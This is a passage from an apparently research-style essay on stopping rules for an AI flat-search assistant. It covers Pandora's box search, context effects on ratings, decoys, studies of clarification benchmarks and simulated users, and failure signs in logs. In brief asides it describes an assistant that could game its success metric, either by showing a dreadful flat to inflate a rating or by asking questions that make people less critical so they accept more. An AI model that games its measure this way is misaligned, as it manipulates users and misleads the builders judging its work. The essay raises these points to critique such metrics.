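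They also tested the idea on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and treated each question as being as bad as 0.3 wrong guesses. Four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and to all ten with a stronger one. Unlike in the model, giving more weight to the worst-off users kept raising the best number of questions, because even a user who answered all ten still gained overall.

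Park and colleagues count every wrong guess equally, which suits an itinerary or an email better than the choice of one flat. Misjudging a renter's taste in kitchens does no harm if the assistant would have recommended the same flat anyway. Chawla and colleagues (2021) study a model closer to this single choice, in which the boxes are independent once the searcher knows the type. If the assistant knew the type, it could use Pandora's rule with that type's reservation values. Until then, each question has to help identify the type as well as find a good flat.

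One method has an expected total cost within a constant factor of the minimum, provided that any two types either have the same distribution for a box or have clearly different ones. But its running time is prohibitive: with three types whose distributions differ by at least ½ (on a scale from 0 to 1), it grows roughly as the number of boxes to the power of 36, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rollout takes far less computation when there are only a few types, because after each answer the assistant only has to update one probability per type and recompute the reservation values.

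## When the answer depends on what else the person has seen

A person may give the same flat a score of 12 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday because they saw another flat in between. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but seeing another flat can shift all the answers in the same direction. Weitzman's model doesn't include this effect, because the reward in a box stays the same whatever other boxes Pandora has opened.

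The other flats a person has seen can affect their answer in three ways. They can shift all of the person's current scores, so that the assistant can no longer compare them with earlier ones. Seeing a third flat can change which of two flats the person prefers, so that even a side-by-side comparison is misleading. Seeing flats can also change what the person wants or give them a new preference, and then there is no fixed value for the assistant to find out.

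### A shift in every score

Suppose the person has scored the incumbent 10. They then see a luxurious penthouse that someone else has just rented, and for the rest of the day they score every flat 3 points lower than they otherwise would. The next flat is worth 12, but they score it 9. An assistant that compares the two scores keeps the incumbent, so the person misses a flat worth 2 points more.

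A side-by-side comparison avoids this mistake. If the person looked at both flats now, they would score the new one 9 and the incumbent 7, so they would say they prefer the new one.

The assistant still needs to know how good the new flat is to decide when to stop. Suppose the new flat is worth 12 to the person, but the assistant has recorded it as a 9. One more flat is left, equally likely to be worth 13 or 0, and the question cost is 1, so its reservation value is 11. The assistant asks about the last flat because 9 is below 11. Since the person already has a flat worth 12, asking loses 0.5 on average compared with stopping.

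The assistant can correct for the shift by asking the person to score the incumbent again. If the score has dropped from 10 to 7, the assistant can add 3 to the other scores from that day. A threshold question also works if the threshold is a flat the person knows and can look at again, but not if it is a score of 11.

### How much the previous candidate matters

In the largest study of this effect, *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) analysed about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 at a consulting company. The organizers assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random, and two other evaluators' ratings provided a separate measure of each candidate's quality. Candidates were less likely to get a yes vote if the previous candidate had received one, by about 15% in the grant interviews and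 40% in the company's.

The previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate in the sequence. In the grant interviews, when the previous candidate was one unit better, the next candidate's rating fell about a quarter as much as it would have if that next candidate had been one unit worse. If the same ratio held for flats, a penthouse would have to be 12 units better than the average flat to lower the next score by 3, so the example above is extreme but possible. But interviewers judge other people against set criteria, while renters report their own tastes and may be more or less easily swayed.

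After a yes vote, the next candidate's chance of a yes fell by about 8 percentage points if the two were relatively similar, for example in gender and field of study, and by about 2 if they were relatively different. This can be a problem for an assistant that follows Pandora's rule, because the rule orders flats by reservation value, and similar flats tend to have similar values and so appear one after another.

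Earlier prices also affect what people pay for housing. *Mistake #37* (Simonsohn and Loewenstein, 2006) studied 928 people who had moved and found that those from more expensive cities rented pricier flats than those from cheaper ones. The movers adjusted their spending as they got used to local prices. *Memory and Reference Prices* explains that people remember rents from their old city, which makes the new rents look surprisingly high or low. *Geographic Price Extrapolation, Learning, and Housing Search* (Saccarola, 2025) found the effect in only one direction in Danish data on home purchases. Buyers from more expensive areas overpaid by roughly 0.4% for each 10% difference in prices, while buyers from cheaper areas showed little systematic overpayment.

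An expensive penthouse can therefore make the next flat look shabby but its rent look reasonable. If it does, scores shift by different amounts for different flats, and an assistant that corrects every score by the change in the incumbent's score will get some of them wrong.

### When a third option misleads a comparison

Suppose the incumbent, worth 10, is large but far from the centre, and the new flat, worth 12, is small and central. The assistant also shows a third flat on the incumbent's street, at the same rent but with slightly less space. The person has no reason to take the third flat, but it makes the incumbent look better, so they may now choose the incumbent over the new flat. Psychologists call the third flat a *decoy* and the change in preference an *attraction effect*. If so, the assistant recommends the wrong flat. It may also conclude that this person cares more about space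 than location, and rank the remaining flats accordingly.

Researchers have disputed for over a decade whether decoys work on realistic options. In an early experiment by Simonson and Tversky, described in *Deviations of rational choice*, 36% of people chose a nice pen over $6, and 46% chose it when the experimenters also offered a plain pen. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with options such as drinks to taste and flats with a photograph of the view, and found no attraction effect in any of them. They also failed to replicate five earlier studies with realistic options, including two by Simonson and Tversky. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 gave reliable results.

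Frederick and colleagues did find the effect when they described options in numbers, and proposed that it depends on numbers. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) showed that pictures can produce it too, if people can see which option has more of something. In one experiment, about 1,450 people chose between a big and a small bottle of olive oil. Adding a second big bottle that was less full made the full big bottle much more popular. When the options differed in colour or style, an inferior copy made the option it resembled less popular. In the table, the target is the option that the decoy resembles.

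| Study | Options | Chose the target without a decoy | With a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick and colleagues | Flats, with a photo of the view | 43% | 48% |
| Frederick and colleagues | Gambles, with the odds as numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Frederick and colleagues | Gambles, with the odds as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Brendl and colleagues | Bottles of different sizes | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Brendl and colleagues | Scarf fabrics | 64.8% | 55.2% |
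| Brendl and colleagues | Logos | 55% | 46% |

The rise for flats could easily be chance, since only 256 people took part. A real listing combines numbers, a floor plan and photographs of the decor, so someone building an assistant can't even be sure whether showing a person an inferior flat would make them more or less likely to choose the better one.

The effect seems to be small in shops. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. When one of two popular wines was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, its share rose by roughly one percentage point. The effect nearly vanished among frequent wine buyers. The researchers inferred what was on the shelves from what customers bought that day, which may have made the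 result less precise. Most renters choose a flat only every few years, so they are probably more like the occasional wine buyers.

If a decoy shifted renters from the flat worth 12 to the one worth 10 at the rate found for bottles, 27 percentage points, they would lose 0.55 on average. At the rate for wine, they would lose 0.02. The loss may be smaller still when one option is clearly better. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) paid people to find the cheapest of several petrol offers and let them revise their choice for some 20 seconds. The attraction effect appeared within seconds, then faded to nothing in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large only when the two main offers were equally good, so choosing either one lost nothing. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) also models decoys as distorting a choice only when the two options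 are hard to compare. Even so, if a decoy sways a renter's choice between two equally good flats, that choice can give the assistant a false idea of their tastes.

A comparison can also mislead without a decoy. Psychologists distinguish *joint evaluation*, judging options side by side, from *separate evaluation*, judging them one at a time, and the two can produce opposite rankings. A renter comparing two flats easily sees that one has 58 square metres and the other 52, and may choose the larger one despite its noisy boiler. Once they live there, they may never notice the extra 6 square metres, but they will hear the boiler every night. People who score options separately can instead overlook a difference that matters, because few know whether a given insulation rating is good until they see it next to another.

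### Preferences that form during the search

The methods so far assume that the person already has a preference and the assistant only has to find out what it is. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shopping agents should also help people build preferences. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so can't say how much they want. Saracay and colleagues divide product features into those a person can answer a question about, such as price; those they can judge only after seeing examples; and those that need a technical explanation.

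They checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten of its features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

The same paper introduces CoShop, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, judging only by the features they have formed a preference about by then. The pair succeeds if the shopper picks the target, which is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly. CoShop has 100 shoppers for each of three catalogues, which cover clothes, films and books.

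Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but it and the shopper succeeded only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 had the best result for any catalogue, 56% for clothes. Its average over all three was 27.7%, compared with 57% when the shoppers could answer any question. Newer models may do better. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target in its five recommendations 65% of the time, so in about 9% of cases the shopper saw the target and chose another item. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

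This is good evidence that an assistant can't rely on questions alone, at least with shoppers who behave like the simulated ones. It is weaker evidence about building preferences. Each shopper's target is fixed from the start, so the agent's explanation can bring out a preference that the target already implies, but it can't change what the shopper wants. *AcCoRD* (2026), another test of shopping agents, comes a little closer by giving some simulated users "triggered" preferences, for unusual options they would be unlikely to think of themselves.

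An assistant can value an explanation the same way as a question. Suppose knowing how much the person cares about insulation would improve the final choice by 2, but the person doesn't know enough to say. If an explanation lets 75% of people answer, it is worth 1.5, and the assistant should give it if the time and effort of reading it and answering come to less than 1.5.

What the person learns can also lower the incumbent's value. Suppose they read about insulation in the listing for flat 1, realize that the incumbent is badly insulated, and now value it at 7 instead of 10. In Weitzman's model, an option's value can't fall after the searcher has found it. If the person would have noticed the cold in their first winter anyway, the incumbent was never worth 10, and the assistant can treat the new score as better information. The case is less clear if photographs of a balcony simply made them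 want one.

### Three ways to handle context

The simplest response is to treat the effect of context as extra random error. This works when many unrelated things push the answers up and down, as they might over several weeks of casual browsing. It fails for the penthouse because, if flats average 7 and the assistant moves each score halfway towards that average, the score of 9 becomes 8, which is even further from the true value of 12.

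Random error can't account for decoys either. In the logistic model, adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the other two. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that decoys violate this condition and a weaker one, that adding an option never makes an existing option more popular. A builder with enough data can include the context in the model instead. *Learning What to Want* describes a model that infers a context from the options on show and predicts the attraction effect. For contrast between successive flats, the builder could estimate how much the last flat's quality lowers the next flat's score and add that amount back.

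To get such data, the assistant has to vary the order in which it shows flats. Across many users, a random order also keeps the same flats from always benefiting from being shown after a weak one. But each renter sees the flats in only one order, so randomizing doesn't protect them individually. To help an individual renter, the assistant can keep similar flats apart. Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated this for the grant interviews and found that it would cut the previous candidate's influence by about 40%. Changing the order may lose very little. In the running example, starting with flat 1 instead of flat 2 loses only 0.1.

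Other remedies for contrast look less promising. The effect was weaker when breaks between interviews were longer, but an assistant that spreads its questions over the day interrupts the person more often. Warning interviewers about contrast effects made no detectable difference in the grant program, and the data rule out a reduction of half or more. Gathering more opinions helps, but both organizations would have needed about ten independent assessments per candidate instead of three to halve the effect on final decisions.

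Decoys are easier to deal with, because the assistant can drop any flat that another flat on the shortlist matches or beats in every respect. The person had no reason to choose it, so the shortlist is worth just as much without it.

The assistant can also check the final choice in a fresh context, for example by showing only the two best flats the next day, in the opposite order. This works best when the first choice was hasty and the influence fades. It fails if the person repeats the choice to be consistent or still has the penthouse in mind, and waiting is risky if someone else might take the flat. Asking "Are you sure?" only about the chosen flat is a weaker check, because the person doesn't see what they would be giving up.

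Suppose a decoy causes an average loss of 0.55, as in the calculation with the bottles, and reconsidering removes two-thirds of the effect, as in the second petrol experiment. Confirmation is then worth 0.37, which is less than the cost of 1 for a separate question. But the assistant has to ask for consent to the lease anyway, and showing the runner-up in the same message adds little effort.

### What the rule should maximize

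All these corrections assume that the option has a true value. In the penthouse example, we assumed it was 12. A real assistant would know only that the person scored the incumbent 10 one day and 7 the next, and either score could be the better guide. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of theory, on which being well off depends on mental states such as happiness, on getting what you prefer, or on having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whatever you feel or want. The first two suggest standards that a builder could measure, namely the person's satisfaction when using the option and their choice after reflection.

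Satisfaction in use means how content the person is with the flat after, say, six months of living there. By this standard, whatever sways them during the search counts as error in their answer. Each flat still has one value, so Pandora's rule can still use posterior means. The movers' gradual adjustment to local rents suggests that some of these influences fade. However, the assistant learns how satisfied people are only with flats they took, and too late to help with that choice. Renters may also compare their home with a friend's, so the later rating may depend on context too.

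Before a person signs a lease, an assistant can observe what they choose after reflection. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes relying on "confirmed choices", those that people say they would want themselves to repeat. He argues that these are a more reliable guide to welfare than choices that stay the same in every context or choices that people can give reasons for. Confirmed choices can settle cases where a person's choices vary with context, which are the cases where an assistant needs help. But a person may reflect and still not know how tiring a commute will be.

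The two standards can lead to different recommendations. Suppose that on reflection the person values a distant flat at 12 and a central one at 10, but that after six months of commuting the distant flat would be worth only 8 to them. The assistant should recommend the distant flat if it goes by their judgment on reflection, and the central flat if it goes by their later experience. If it knows that similar renters came to regret the commute, it should say so before asking for confirmation, because the person may then revise their valuation and both standards may favour the same flat. If they still want the distant flat, the assistant has good reason to respect their choice, since they have heard the evidence and it is their home.

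The search itself can also affect how happy someone is. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) considers decisions in which choosing causes guilt, pride or anxiety, and measures welfare by combining people's choices with their reported well-being. If seeing the penthouse changed only the numbers the person gives, the assistant should correct those numbers. But if seeing it leaves them less happy in any flat they later take, showing it has harmed them, and the assistant should avoid showing splendid flats that the person can't have.

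A rating the person gives just after the search is a poor standard, because an assistant can raise it without finding a better flat. Suppose seeing a dreadful flat first raises the person's rating of the next one by 3, and 1 point is deducted for the extra question. An assistant that maximizes the rating after this deduction appears to gain 2 points, although the person gets the same flat and has wasted their time.

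If the builder accepts that preferences can really change during the search, a flat's value may depend on everything the person saw before it, and a single reservation value per flat is no longer enough. Planning is still possible for a short list. The interviews suggest that a flat's value depends on which others the person has seen and which came last. With ten flats, that means keeping track of about 5,000 combinations. If the whole order matters, the number rises to almost 10 million.

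The builder would still have to decide which preferences count, the ones the person had before the search or the ones they have after it. Suppose the person valued the incumbent at 10 and a flat with a balcony at 9 before seeing any balconies, but now values the incumbent at 8 and the flat with a balcony at 11. Moving to the flat with the balcony loses 1 by the old preferences and gains 3 by the new ones. A cautious assistant could avoid showing options mainly to create a new want, while still explaining features the person would notice after moving in. It should show flats with balconies if the person asks to see them.

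## Testing a stopping rule and spotting its failures

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's estimates are right. A language model often has to supply those estimates, and recent experiments give some idea of how well it does.

### An assistant built on the one-step test

Dong and colleagues had a language model carry out the whole calculation. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and writes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. It predicts how likely the user is to give each answer, then estimates the probabilities again as if the user had given that answer. The assistant uses these figures to choose its question and apply the one-step test.

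The assistant had to guess an animal from a list of 100, diagnose a patient with one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and buy a product after the researchers had removed details from the request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did all four tasks. The assistants used for comparison asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, followed a prompt to ask when unsure, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. No live users answered the questions, and the researchers assumed a fixed penalty for each question.

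One example shows why a confidence threshold can fail. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The assistant with a 90% threshold stopped after nine medical questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the one-step assistant asked 13 and got it right. In the animal game, the one-step assistant guessed correctly after eight questions, with only 55% confidence, while the threshold assistant asked 17.

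The paper's tables contain five losses for the one-step assistant, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions.

| Model and task | Question cost | One-step assistant | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (fixed number) |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |
| Gemini, shopping | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.51 (confidence threshold) |
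| Gemini, animals and diagnosis | 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| Gemini, animals and diagnosis | 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

Even if the two shopping results count as ties, three losses remain. That is one more than the claim allows, unless the count leaves out some of these conditions. The largest gain that Dong and colleagues report is 1.36 points, for Gemini on animals and diagnosis at a cost of 0.05. Each score on this task is the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. Another table in the paper lists 4.05 against 3.79 for the same model, task and cost, a gain of only 0.26.

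The loss at a cost of 0.20 is the most informative result, because an assistant with accurate estimates that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost can't do worse on average than one that never asks. Gemini therefore probably overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

### Asking, acting and being corrected

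In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assistant, REVOIR, on open-ended requests. For an ambiguous factual question, a language model proposes five interpretations and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR estimates the value of acting by drafting a response, scoring it against every interpretation and taking the weighted average. It estimates the value of asking by drafting five questions, simulating the user's reply under each interpretation, and scoring the response it would then give. It asks the best question if that question's value, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting.

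If the user can correct a poor response, responding also produces information, so REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt. In a search for flats, recommending one and hearing "too noisy" can replace a question. With a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the largest word budget, allowing corrections cut the average number of questions from 5.6 to 2.6, and users made an average of 1.3 corrections.

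A message carries no penalty up to a word budget, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. REVOIR can therefore ask any number of short questions without penalty, so the penalty doesn't account for interruptions or fatigue. The researchers chose the budgets, and language models played the users.

The small model scored 0.49 out of 1 for correctness when it asked no questions. REVOIR raised this to 0.54 with 1.9 questions on average, but only to 0.55 with 5.6. Another variant asked questions to reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent, whether or not this improved the answer. At the largest budget, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.54.

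On household tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The penalty per question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so this result is little help in deciding when to stop if questions are a real burden.

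With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, long direct answers that covered several interpretations of an ambiguous request scored higher than responses from any of the assistants that could ask questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalize length. A renter might likewise prefer a shortlist to another question.

### How the value of an answer changes with delay

Gulati and colleagues varied when the answer arrived. They took 84 tasks, removed information about the goal, the source of the data, a constraint or the background, and put it back 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the usual number of steps. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three tries.

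| Task and missing information | 10% | 50% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Using online tools, data source | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Repairing software, goal | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Repairing software, data source | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

When agents used online tools, learning the goal lost most of its value early, but learning the data source still helped slightly at the halfway point. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That was not true of the software tasks, where all four kinds of information still helped 90% of the way through. Each figure in the table comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be due to chance.

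In the study's companion test of 300 sessions, agents decided for themselves when to ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Weitzman's rule doesn't cover the loss from asking too late, because it assumes that nothing Pandora does before opening a box makes its contents less useful. An assistant that books viewings before asking about stairs may have wasted a day by the time it gets the answer. A fair comparison of two rules therefore has to let the assistant ask questions under either rule before it commits to anything.

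### Simulated and real users

How well a stopping rule works depends on how people respond to being asked, and simulated users reproduce those responses poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start than the people did, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the assistant more favourably. An assistant that stops asking too early could look fine in simulation because the simulated user has already given information that a person would have left out.

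In one example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated user gives a phone number before the agent asks for it. This removes the step the task was meant to test, but the agent's score may not change. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

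Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user by asking nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases. But people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, so an assistant whose stopping rule is tuned on this simulator may keep asking after a real person is satisfied.

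Trials with real users are rarer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered trial with 76 people and 456 sessions in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Participants saw a picture, described it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a fuller description for an image generator. An assistant trained on simulated conversations produced closer matches to the original picture than the untrained version, with fewer questions and in less time.

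This is good evidence that training can improve the questions, but the person decided when to stop. In simulations where the trained assistants decided, they asked fewer questions than there were missing details. The share of those details they recovered was 7–13 percentage points lower than when they had to ask one question for each. The researchers call this under-asking. But the training reward didn't account for the burden of answering questions, so stopping there might be right for someone who finds the questions tiresome.

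Zheng and colleagues also studied real people, but they compared asking two fixed questions with asking none, so their trial doesn't test a stopping rule either. It does show why immediate acceptance is a poor measure of success. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of all recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for people who were asked none. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, but 43% when it was elsewhere. An assistant that maximizes acceptance could learn to ask questions because they make people less critical.

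### A test of the order

Pandora's selection rule remains untested, because neither these experiments nor the simulated shopping test CoShop compares an assistant that orders candidates by reservation value with one that uses the same estimates but a different order.

A builder could run such a test by giving each participant a score sheet that lists what each flat is worth to them. A computer fills in the sheets at random, using probabilities that the assistant knows. Participants earn money according to the flat they end up with, minus a fee for each question. One version of the assistant asks first about the flat with the highest reservation value. The other versions start with the flat that has the largest one-step gain, the flat with the highest average value, or a random flat. All versions use the one-step test to decide when to stop, so any difference in earnings comes from the order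 in which they ask about the flats.

The choice of flats strongly affects whether a trial can detect the benefit of the better order. With flats 1 and 2, that order gains only 0.1, which is too little to detect in a trial of ordinary size. For an example with a larger difference, suppose the incumbent is worth 10 and a question costs 1. A modern flat has a 70% chance of being worth 14, an old one has a 50% chance of being worth 15.5, and each is otherwise worth 0. The modern flat has the larger one-step gain, but the old one has the higher reservation value, 13.5 against 12.6. Asking about the old flat first yields 12.65 on average, compared with 12.33 for asking about the modern one first.

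The table gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Flats in the test | Gain from the better order | People, if every rule uses the same answers | People, if each person meets one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 1,640 | 29,900 |
| Modern and old flats | 0.33 | 90 | 1,250 |

The smaller numbers are possible because answers in Weitzman's model don't depend on the order of the questions, so the builder can ask each participant about both flats and then calculate what every rule would have earned.

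With exact answers and score sheets, the mathematics already gives the result, so this first stage mainly checks the software and the instructions. The builder can then change one condition at a time:

- **Noise.** The computer reverses 20% of the answers. The better order should now reverse too, with the modern flat first ahead by 0.20. An assistant that takes answers at face value would still start with the old flat.
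- **Comparisons.** Participants say only whether they prefer a new flat to the incumbent. This should make no difference with the modern and old flats, because each has only one value above 10. Adding the earlier flat worth 19, 11 or 0 to flats 1 and 2 should produce a loss of about 0.27.
- **Context.** Participants judge real options by their own tastes, and a random half first see a splendid option they can't have. Each person must meet only one rule here, because the order may change the answers.

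The context test has no score sheet, so it needs a different measure of success. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, defines an assistant's value as the improvement in outcomes over a baseline minus the added burden, with weights stated in advance. The outcome could be how satisfied people are after using what they chose, converted into the same units as the burden of asking a question. Lunches or films would be more practical to test than flats, because people can report back the next day. None of the 13 datasets and studies that the survey compares in detail followed individual users over the long term.

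### Signs of failure in the logs

Once the assistant is in use, the builder can look for failures in its records. The assistant should record its estimates before it asks each question, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.

**Predicted gains may not appear.** If the assistant gives flats like flat 2 a one-in-five chance of being excellent, about 20 of 100 people should love them. If only 10 do, the shortfall is 2.5 standard errors and the assistant is probably too optimistic. If 20 people say they love the flat but are disappointed after moving in, the assistant predicted their answers correctly, but the answers were misleading. The likely causes are that people answered carelessly, the assistant took their ratings at face value, or it had just shown them a dreadful flat.

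Some people will return to the search even if the assistant stopped at the right time. Suppose the incumbent is worth 14 and the only flat left, flat 2, has a reservation value of 13. The assistant should stop, even though one person in five would have preferred flat 2. The builder should check whether people return more often than the estimates imply, and what they choose when they do. If they often take a flat that was already on the list, the assistant may have set the question cost too high or underestimated how good that flat could turn out to be. If they reject the recommended flat at the viewing, the assistant probably overrated it. Regret after very short conversations may mean that the one-step test missed a useful plan of several questions, which can happen when answers are noisy.

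The logs don't record what would have happened if the assistant had asked once more. *Stop or Clarify?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system with the same limitation. The system uses similar past cases to estimate the benefit of another search for evidence, but it can learn only from searches it made.

An assistant can fill this gap by occasionally tossing a coin when asking and stopping look almost equally good. If the expected gain is within 0.1 of the question cost, this loses at most 0.05 on average, provided the estimates are right. Tang and colleagues recommend recording the probability of each action so that the builder can use the logs to estimate how another rule would have done. If the assistant started with a long shot in a quarter of sessions, each of those sessions counts four times in the estimate for a rule that always does so. The estimate quickly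 becomes unreliable in long conversations, because a session with five choices that each had a one-in-four chance would count 1,024 times.

**Answers that never change the recommendation.** Four out of five answers about flat 2 should leave the recommendation unchanged, so one such answer means little. But the chance that 20 people in a row dislike such flats is about 1%, so if that happens, something is probably wrong. The answers may be too noisy to raise any flat above the incumbent, or the assistant may be asking about a feature that all the remaining flats share. It may also be asking just to reduce its uncertainty, like the variant of REVOIR, or a software error may be discarding the answers. The builder should count changes over whole conversations, because some useful questions, like the one about parking, only change which question comes next.

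**People who leave midway.** When people leave midway, the assistant may be underestimating the burden of its questions, especially if more people leave after the third or fourth. But some may leave because they have already found a flat they like, so the builder should check what they did next. Excluding people who leave from the results favours assistants that ask too much. Suppose people who finish with one assistant average 13 after subtracting the burden of the questions, but 20% leave early with an incumbent worth 10, minus 1 for the questions they answered. The true average is 12.2, below the 12.5 of an assistant that loses nobody. A button for "enough questions, show me the best one" would make it clearer why people stopped, and would still give those tired of answering a recommendation.
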